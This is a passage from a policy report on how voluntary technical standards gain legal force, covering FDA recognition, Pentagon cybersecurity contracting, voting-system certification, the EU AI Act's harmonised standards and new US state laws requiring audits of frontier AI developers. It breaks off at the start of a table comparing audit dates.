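Recognition is gentler because it leaves the standard optional. Since 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to recognise consensus standards for medical devices. A manufacturer seeking approval can declare that its device conforms to a recognised standard, such as IEC 60601-1 on the safety of electrical medical equipment, and then submit less evidence on that point. It may instead prove safety another way, which takes more work. The declaration helps only with what the standard covers, so the maker of an electrically safe heart monitor must still show that it reads heartbeats correctly. The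 FDA also recognises IEC 62304, which covers how companies develop medical software but not whether a model's advice is good.

Under deferral, a regulator does not issue its own rule because a voluntary standard is adequate. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if compliance would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply in substantial numbers. Window blind cords, for example, can strangle children. The commission judged the industry's 2018 standard adequate for blinds sold off the shelf but not for custom-made ones, so it issued a stricter rule for custom blinds in 2022. The manufacturers sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down, partly because the commission's cost-benefit analysis was flawed.

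Deferring to a voluntary standard works only if the industry believes the regulator can carry out its threat to write mandatory rules. No federal agency has a general power to write safety rules for AI models, so AI developers have less reason than window-blind makers to write an adequate standard themselves.

### Buyers

A buyer can make a standard binding on its suppliers through its contracts, without a new law. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, on how contractors should protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. NIST could not punish anyone for ignoring it, but the Pentagon wrote it into contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

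For years the contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid.

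The Pentagon had already begun work on a remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, established in 2019, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Contractors must reach a set level to win a contract, and those that handle the more sensitive information must meet all 110 requirements of the NIST text. In the first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, contractors could assess themselves. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many more contractors to hire outside assessors.

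On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reports that the department blamed prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. SC Media reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion.

The NIST requirements still bind contractors, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation*. But the Pentagon will rely on self-assessments and government inspections of selected companies, which means giving up most of the outside checking. After MORSECORP, that is a real loss. More than half of respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but many were contractors who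 would otherwise have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is better evidence about cost than about security. The task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Finding enough assessors would be harder for AI. The Pentagon ran short of them after years of notice, even though its 110 requirements were fairly stable. A large buyer that suddenly required outside evaluation of every AI system would be competing for far fewer qualified people.

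### Courts and insurers

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care, and a published standard can help either side. The *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 concerned two tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The owner pointed out that most tugs didn't carry radios, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

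A developer that meets every voluntary standard can still lose a lawsuit. Suppose a patient is harmed because its medical model misinterpreted a message in Spanish. The developer could show the jury its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the patient's lawyer could ask why nobody had tested the model in Spanish. A developer that had ignored NIST's advice on testing would be in a worse position, because the lawyer could show the jury that advice.

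The law firm Ropes & Gray expects something similar to happen with the government's voluntary testing of AI models for hacking ability. It warns that widely used voluntary frameworks "have a tendency to harden into de facto standards of care." The prediction is reasonable, but the firm cites no case in which a court has treated an AI framework this way. The tests are also classified, which would make them hard to present to a jury.

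Organizations that write standards can be liable too. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington State upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, after a teenager was paralysed in a dive. The association's standard had approved that kind of diving board for that kind of pool. Groups of AI evaluators that publish their own specifications should probably take legal advice.

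Insurers can act before anyone is hurt. Fire insurers supported the laboratory that William Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894, now Underwriters Laboratories, because badly made electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. Today an insurer usually asks about a company's precautions on the application form, and a false answer can void the policy. In July 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber insurance of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity, besides a password, for access to its systems. Within weeks, the company agreed to cancel the policy.

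An insurer could ask the hospital similar questions about outside testing of its medical model. But insurers focus on losses they might have to pay for. If the model slightly delays care for thousands of Spanish-speaking patients and none of them sues, the premium may never reflect it.

### The voting-system guidelines

The closest precedent for AI is probably the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), because NIST helps write them, accredited laboratories test voting systems against them, and many states have made them compulsory.

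*Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023) traces the federal guidelines for voting systems to a 1975 study by the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, which followed reports of problems with computerised vote counting. The study proposed federal guidelines, and the Federal Election Commission issued the first voluntary set in 1990. From 1994, an association of state election directors ran a programme to test machines against them.

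In the 2000 presidential election, officials in Florida could not agree on how to read punch cards with half-detached holes. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and made it responsible for the voluntary guidelines. The Act also set a few requirements for every voting system used in a federal election. These included a paper record that officials can recount by hand and an error rate no higher than the limit in the 2002 voluntary standards, which allowed at most one error in 500,000 ballot positions during testing. Congress thus made that limit legally binding but left the rest of the standards voluntary.

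A committee of 15, chaired by the director of NIST, helps draft the Election Assistance Commission's voluntary guidelines for voting systems. Two larger boards, one of which includes election officials from every state, then have at least 90 days to review the draft. The public can comment in writing and at a hearing, and three of the four commissioners must vote for the final text. The commission has adopted three versions, in 2005, 2015 and 2021.

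The current version, VVSG 2.0, starts with 15 broad principles and gets more specific from there. One principle is that all voters can use the system, whatever their abilities. The guidelines under it call for every voter to have equivalent information and options. VVSG 2.0 also has more than 1,000 detailed requirements for what manufacturers build. Where a requirement is open to interpretation, the commission adds "test assertions" so that different laboratories test it the same way. NIST's guidelines on AI evaluation are much less detailed.

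A manufacturer that wants federal certification for a voting machine sends it to a laboratory that the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has accredited, after an assessment by NIST's laboratory accreditation programme. The laboratory tests the machine and reports to the EAC, whose staff review the report and recommend a decision. The laboratory must also deposit the source code with the EAC. No federal law requires a manufacturer to apply, but one that does must follow the certification programme's procedures, according to the EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0*.

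States have made parts of this system binding in different ways. The counts below come from a chart in the Election Assistance Commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025). Some states appear in more than one row.

| What state law requires | Number of states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal certification | 11, plus the District of Columbia | Delaware |
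| Testing by a federally accredited laboratory | 25 | Arizona |
| Testing to federal standards | 18, plus the District of Columbia | Kentucky |
| None of these | 13 | Florida, which has its own programme |

This chart shows 37 states requiring some part of the federal programme, although the text of the same document gives 41. *Election Assistance Commission Updates Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives 38. Tennessee may be one reason for the discrepancy. The chart puts it in the last row, even though the EAC quotes a Tennessee law requiring federal certification of certain new ballot scanners. Including Tennessee would bring the chart's total to 38.

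The guidelines affect the other states too. Shanton finds that the programme shapes the machines vendors develop because so many states use it. A company that wants to sell in Texas and Ohio has to meet the federal guidelines, and designing a separate machine for Maine would be wasteful.

The guidelines were slow to take effect even after they became binding. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021 but did not certify a machine to it until 7 July 2025. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* lists only four systems certified to VVSG 2.0, so most certified machines in use still follow older versions. The large voting machine manufacturer ES&S explains in its *VVSG FAQ* that the EAC lets companies continue to fix bugs and security faults in systems certified to the 2005 version.

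States that rely on a federal guideline also depend on whoever controls it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the EAC to amend VVSG 2.0 and, within 180 days, to take "appropriate action" to rescind certifications based on earlier standards. Near the end of that period, only one voting system had a VVSG 2.0 certificate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025). If the EAC had cancelled the older certificates at once, the 11 states that require federal certification might have had almost no systems they could lawfully buy. The EAC instead drafted a revision, VVSG 2.1, which was still under review in October 2026. A state that wrote NIST's AI guidelines into law would take on the same risk, and NIST's AI work already changed direction when the president last changed.

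The precedent is also limited because a voting machine has a narrow job. A laboratory can mark a thousand ballots and know exactly what the count should be. Nobody has a comparable way to check a letter to an anxious patient, so it would be much harder to write a thousand testable requirements for the medical model.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act first sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. European standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that make those requirements specific. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

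The standards remain voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them has to find its own way to prove it obeys the law. This arrangement resembles the FDA's use of recognised standards, except that it applies across a whole statute.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) shows how much work that proof involves. It sorts the Act's obligations into 11 broad requirements and breaks each into checks. Human oversight, for instance, becomes several checks, including one that an operator can take control of the system at any time. The paper stresses that other breakdowns are possible. Two careful companies could therefore prepare different evidence for the same legal duty, and neither would know in advance whether a regulator would accept its evidence.

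The standards were supposed to prevent this, but they are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by April 2025. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses were worried because there were still not enough standards or technical guidelines shortly before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026.

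The EU postponed the rules less than a week before the first deadline. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to high-risk systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before they had to meet the requirements.

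An earlier version of the plan, described by the trade association Leaseurope, would have started the countdown to the rules taking effect only when the standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest possible date for stand-alone systems. Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive for companies on standards committees to work slowly and so postpone their own obligations. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will again have to choose between delaying the law and enforcing it when companies don't know how to follow it.

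American lawmakers could face the same problem if they required outside audits before anyone had written usable criteria. The other American routes mostly avoid it, because a buyer or regulator can't cite a standard until it exists.

### Adopting versions that don't exist yet

AI standards change often, so a law that cites only the current version of one will soon be out of date. If the law also covers future versions, whoever revises the standard can change what the law requires.

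Federal regulations cite a particular edition of a standard, so if the publisher revises the text, the agency must amend its rule to adopt the new edition. Contracts can be looser and follow whichever edition is current. The Pentagon's standard clause required contractors to follow the version of NIST's Special Publication 800-171 in effect when it invited bids. Just before NIST replaced Revision 2 in May 2024, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2, because otherwise new contracts would have immediately imposed the new requirements before contractors were prepared for them.

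A survey by the Election Assistance Commission (2020) found that state laws refer to federal voting standards in several ways. Colorado's statute required machines to meet the 2002 standards, which were by then 18 years old. Connecticut's referred to federal standards "as amended from time to time" but left the final decision on each machine to a state official. Ohio's accepts machines that meet either the 2002 standards or the most recent guidelines. If it had not allowed the 2002 standards, a literal reading could have left the state with no lawful machine for the more than four years between the adoption of VVSG 2.0 and the first certification under it.

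Adopting future versions may also be unconstitutional, because courts limit how far a legislature may hand its power to make law to others. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law told doctors to rate injuries using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. The guide was in its fourth edition when legislators passed that provision in 1996, and doctors were using the sixth by the time Mary Ann Protz's case reached the state's supreme court. The association's revisions could affect how long an injured worker received full benefits. The court struck the provision down in 2017, and the next year the legislature passed a new one that named the sixth edition.

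Some state courts are less strict, and citing a federal agency's guidelines may be safer than citing a private association's. But a state would risk a lawsuit if it required "the current version of AIUC-1", a private certification standard for AI agents that its owner revises every quarter.

Congress found a good compromise for cribs, high chairs and other baby products. When a standards body revises a standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has made mandatory, the new version normally becomes law 180 days after the body notifies the commission. The commission can stop this within 90 days if it finds that the revision does not improve safety. This keeps the law current while letting a public agency refuse a bad revision. For AI, the hard part might be having enough experts at the agency to read each revision in 90 days.

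### Who may read the law

If a standards body sells a text that becomes law and nobody may copy it, people have to pay to find out what the law requires of them. Letting anyone copy the text would avoid this, but fewer people would then buy it.

Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit run by Carl Malamud, posted hundreds of standards online that governments had incorporated into law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that posting incorporated standards free of charge for noncommercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court noted that the standards bodies had shown little evidence of lost sales.

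The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and its decision does not clearly protect companies that sell copies or cover editions that no government has adopted. A different appeals court went further in an earlier case, *Veeck*, holding in 2002 that a private building code enters the public domain, as law, once a town enacts it. Europe's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the public interest required the European Commission to release harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law.

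If a state made ISO/IEC 42001 mandatory, a nonprofit could make a strong case for posting the adopted edition despite its copyright. NIST's guidelines don't raise this issue, because works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to prefer NIST's guidelines where they cover the same topics as the ISO standard.

### From "should" to "shall"

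Most guidance on AI evaluation only recommends practices, and it would be unfair to fine anyone for not following a recommendation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran into this problem in the 1970s. Congress had given the new agency two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual public comment. Under one of these standards, workers "should" have a ladder or another safe way onto a scaffold. OSHA changed the word to "shall" and cited Kennecott Copper for a violation. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled for the company because OSHA had made the recommendation mandatory without giving anyone the chance to object. OSHA revoked many of its remaining advisory provisions in 1984.

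The court's point also applies to AI. A developer's representative on a committee may accept a demanding provision that says "should" because the company can ignore it, but would have opposed the provision if it said "shall". A committee that agrees to a recommendation has therefore not agreed to make it mandatory.

Changing the verb is easier than making the requirement precise enough to enforce. If a state turned the advice on assessment in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into "developers shall undergo regular independent assessment", a developer could hold one every five years, have a friendly colleague from another team carry it out, and claim to have complied. A court might refuse to impose a penalty if it found the words too vague to give fair warning.

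An enforceable rule for the medical model might read: "Before releasing a new version, the developer shall have it tested on at least 1,000 patient messages, including at least 300 in Spanish, by a laboratory in which the developer holds no financial interest, and shall give the full report to every hospital that buys that version." An inspector could check compliance, but the legislature would still have to define a new version, name an enforcer and set a penalty. A small developer might also reasonably object to paying for a 1,000-message test after changing one line of the model's instructions.

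## AI laws and pledges that already rely on standards

Several American AI laws already rely on standards that other organizations are expected to write. Illinois will require audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards". California and New York require the largest developers to explain what they do with national and international standards, and Texas protects some companies that follow a NIST framework. Legislators chose much of the wording in these laws before any suitable standard existed. The six companies in the White House accord have also promised to adopt standards, which they will write themselves.

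### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

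The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an audit, so the maker of a small medical model does not. If a frontier developer's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and must retain an auditor from 1 April.

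The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An Illinois auditor would therefore have no reason to examine a chatbot that gave slightly bad medical advice to five million people, even if the country's largest developer sold it.

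The computing threshold may become outdated because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and the Act would not cover it. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes in its annual reports, but the first is not due until 1 January 2029.

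### What the auditor compares with what

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

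The statute limits the audit to Section 10, which deals with frameworks, model reports and audits, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report without checking whether the developer had reported incidents on time.

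An auditing standard covers how to carry out an audit, but the auditor also needs criteria to compare the evidence with. Illinois supplies some that anyone can check, such as whether a framework exists, addresses all ten subjects and has had its annual review. The developer writes the rest, because the auditor must also judge whether the developer followed its own framework.

Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a specific commitment in that framework can make a voluntary guideline, even a draft, close to law for that company. Suppose a developer's framework says, "Before each release, we test the model's knowledge of biological weapons using every practice in NIST AI 800-2." If the developer skips one practice before a release, the auditor has a deviation to report. If the framework instead says, "We take account of NIST guidance where appropriate," the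 developer could ignore AI 800-2 completely and the auditor would find it hard to object.

The Act thus gives developers a reason to promise little. A company can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The publicity may deter some companies, since it would be awkward to admit publicly that they dropped a test because it was too expensive.

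### "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices"

The auditor's work must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act doesn't define the phrase or name any document.

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' rules for auditing the financial statements of private companies. An audit under these rules leads to an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly presented. Legislators presumably didn't intend to require a financial audit of OpenAI, so a court would have to read the phrase more loosely.

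The institute's attestation standards would fit better. Accountants use these for reports on other subjects, such as whether a company has complied with a regulation. They would require an AI auditor to stay independent, gather enough evidence and keep proper records. Their requirement for "suitable criteria", which must be relevant, objective, measurable and complete, could be a serious obstacle. If a framework says only that the company "will not release a model that poses unacceptable risk", an accountant following these standards should probably decline to give an opinion on it.

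"Best practices" is broader and could include texts by evaluators, such as AEF-1 or the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues. But these texts leave a lot open. The Act doesn't specify which level it expects, so one auditor could spend three weeks with the limited access of the lowest level, another could spend two years with access to everything, and both could cite the same paper.

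The gap soon drew criticism. Bramwell (2026) argues in the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

No settled standard exists for auditing frontier AI, but the task is less strange than the column suggests. A competent firm could use ordinary methods to establish that a developer promised four tests before release, ran three, and let the head of sales approve skipping the fourth. The lack of a standard matters when the auditor has to decide whether the three tests were any good.

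It isn't clear that Illinois intends the auditor to decide that. The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but it doesn't have to give an opinion on whether the model is safe. A developer with weak tests could therefore pass if it described them honestly and performed them as described, much as a company with a poor model can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

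The Act also does not assign anyone to write the missing standard. The emergency management agency collects fees, receives reports and recommends amendments, but it is not instructed to make rules for auditors. If the attorney general sued over a superficial audit, a judge might be the first official to say what the phrase means. More likely, the first few audit reports will set the standard in practice, because later auditors will copy them and call the result generally accepted. That would give a handful of developers and the auditors they choose a lot of influence over the standard.

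### The auditor's independence, access and report

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. In auditing, a "financial interest" usually means a holding such as shares or a loan, so an accounting firm that also earned $20 million a year from advising the developer might well be eligible. The report would at least have to disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it. The developer chooses the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval.

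The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", including experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. A large accounting firm could meet that condition by having hired a specialist laboratory before. This sensibly lets firms combine their skills, but on a literal reading the experts don't have to work on the audit itself. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, so readers can check whether the experts did.

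The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and would be wise to get the developer's agreement before signing the contract.

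The report must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, describe the method and the information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why.

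State officials may not see much more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets them request access to it, but still "with redactions". However, another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. As the text stands, the attorney general might need a subpoena to read the redacted material.

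There is no deadline for finishing an audit either. The developer must retain an auditor each year, but the 30 days for publication start only when it receives the report. A developer that retained an auditor in December 2028 would arguably have complied for that year, and the public might not see the first report until the middle of 2029.

Only the attorney general can enforce the audit duty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least about $1 million, so in the first year, skipping the audit might be no more expensive than having one. Public embarrassment and the higher penalty for a second violation are probably better deterrents. The Act does not penalize auditors for doing the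 job badly.

Lawyers may also make the reports less candid. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit can become a "roadmap" for regulators and that its findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. This is ordinary legal advice, but a report that lawyers have shaped to limit legal risk will be less useful to everyone else.

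### Federal guidance as a substitute

The Illinois law could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are good enough to replace the state's requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow one of these instead, and it violates Illinois law if it later fails to comply.

To qualify, the federal text must contain incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, aim to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent audits. No federal standard yet meets these requirements. Current NIST guidelines fall far short because they don't require anyone to hire an auditor. The guidelines that the VET AI Act would have NIST write probably wouldn't qualify either, since they would let companies decide whether to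 hire one.

### California's attempt to define an auditor

California is the most likely place for an official text on AI auditing to appear first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, creates a designation for "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. The agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditing organisations and AI companies, and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. A verification organisation may accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, but not fees that depend on its conclusions. The agency will have procedures for suspending organisations that hide conflicts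 of interest or misstate their qualifications.

Applicants tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use, so the state will approve evaluators who propose their own tests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a new state commission write minimum standards for legal compliance, as well as advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum. The enacted law has neither set of standards, so California may define a competent auditor well but still lack a common standard for the audits themselves.

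SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer therefore gains some evidence in its favour but no immunity. That seems about right, because the jury can still consider whether the audit examined what went wrong.

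The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must sign a statement that they followed the rules, and must turn down work if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because they already answer to their own board.

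Legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on its audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and join the developer days later, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevented it. A 12-month ban might have been hard to keep with so few qualified people available, but a three-month ban would have been better than none.

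The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told a committee that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. Her worry is reasonable, since buyers may well mistake a registration number for proof of skill. But without a registry, the same inconsistent auditors would still be working, and there would be no public place to report their misconduct.

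Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, says state lawmakers are using NIST's standards as a baseline. It also calls NIST's AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognised framework of its kind, which is wrong because ISO/IEC 42001 is another. The larger problem is that NIST wrote the framework for companies managing their own risks, and it doesn't specify how much evidence an auditor should collect or when to refuse to sign.

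Illinois could accept California's criteria as evidence of good practice, so that auditors would not have to satisfy the two states separately. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first auditors may have to agree on their methods before they have read the criteria.

### The standards clause in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois Act took this wording from SB 53.

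New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after passage to bring it closer to California's law, and DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the New York, California and Illinois laws as using one template. Some summaries still describe the original New York act. Levi and colleagues, for example, give its threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and its minimum computing cost of $100 million.

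Each part of the standards clause is hard to apply today:

- *National standards.* The obvious American text is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is a guideline and not a consensus standard. A literal-minded lawyer could say that it doesn't count.
- *International standards.* ISO/IEC 42001 certainly counts, and so would the new ISO series on testing AI systems. Neither says how much help with a biological weapon is too much.
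- *Industry-consensus best practices.* This could mean the Frontier Model Forum's publications, the evaluators' AEF-1, or whatever the five largest developers all happen to do. The laws don't say whose consensus matters.

Even if the documents were better, the clause would require little of developers. They have to describe how they approach incorporating standards, but they don't have to incorporate them. "Our policy team reviews new standards every quarter and adopts those it considers useful" would probably be enough. The advantage of such a loose clause is that it won't go out of date. If a good standard for testing biological risks appeared in 2029, developers would have to address it in their frameworks or let the public see that they had left it out, without any new legislation.

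Neither California nor New York requires an audit, as Cooley notes, but both states considered requiring one. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to retain an auditor each year who followed "best practices for auditors". An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law. When Illinois revived the idea, its drafters still lacked the auditing standard they needed, and they used much the same wording as SB 1047.

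Because the three states' requirements overlap, a developer can largely use one framework for all of them. An Illinois audit will therefore, in effect, examine the document that California and New York rely on. Residents of those two states can read the redacted report on the developer's website, even though their own legislatures didn't require it.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

AI laws in Texas and Colorado name particular documents, which is clearer than referring to "best practices". The laws use these documents to define a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies that follow a named standard.

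The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The profile, which NIST published in July 2024, applies the Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

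This protection is narrow. NIST's profile matters only if an internal review finds the problem, because the Texas law separately protects a company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint, whether or not it follows a framework. Such a review may find little, since the bans mostly concern intentional conduct and a company usually knows what it intended, though a large one might discover what a rogue team had been doing. The defence applies only to the AI act's own bans, so it wouldn't help a company such as Pieces Technologies if the state accused it of false advertising.

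It is also unclear what substantial compliance with the profile would involve. NIST lists about 200 suggested actions for a company to choose from according to its own risks. It didn't write the profile to settle whether a company that takes 120 of them has substantially complied, or whether that would change if the other 80 included all the testing. No accredited certificate settles this either. And because Texas refers to the "most recent version", NIST could change the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

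Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave standards a larger role. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, including those about health care, and it counted limited English as a protected characteristic. If the hospital's model had helped decide which patients saw a doctor first, and had handled messages in Spanish badly, the hospital could have faced a claim. It would have had a defence if it found and fixed the fault itself and otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent framework, or one designated by the attorney general.

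Because the defence required a company to fix the fault, it served the public better than one based on paperwork alone. But it still depended on "compliance" with a NIST framework that has no pass mark. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have been easier to show a judge, and might have steered companies towards the standard that costs money. Colorado's legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and kept debating how to replace it, so a company should check which text is in force before relying on the defence.

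### The June order and its secret standard

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 relies on a classified test, a kind of standard, to identify models for voluntary early review by the government.

Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking ability, because publishing it would help developers train their models to do well on it and might give attackers ideas. But it also means no one outside the programme can use the test as a standard. A private auditor could confirm that a developer had submitted a model, but not that the model had been judged fairly. A state couldn't cite the test in a law either, because companies couldn't read what the law required. The order also doesn't call for independent audits, so Illinois couldn't designate the order as a substitute for its own rules.

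### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to outside assurance, because the companies agreed to bring in external auditors. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord had no timetable at first, but on 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and the White House announced dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates and notes that the pledges remain voluntary.

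The table sets these dates beside those in the state laws.

| Date | Auditors and reviews | Standards and criteria |
|---|---|---|
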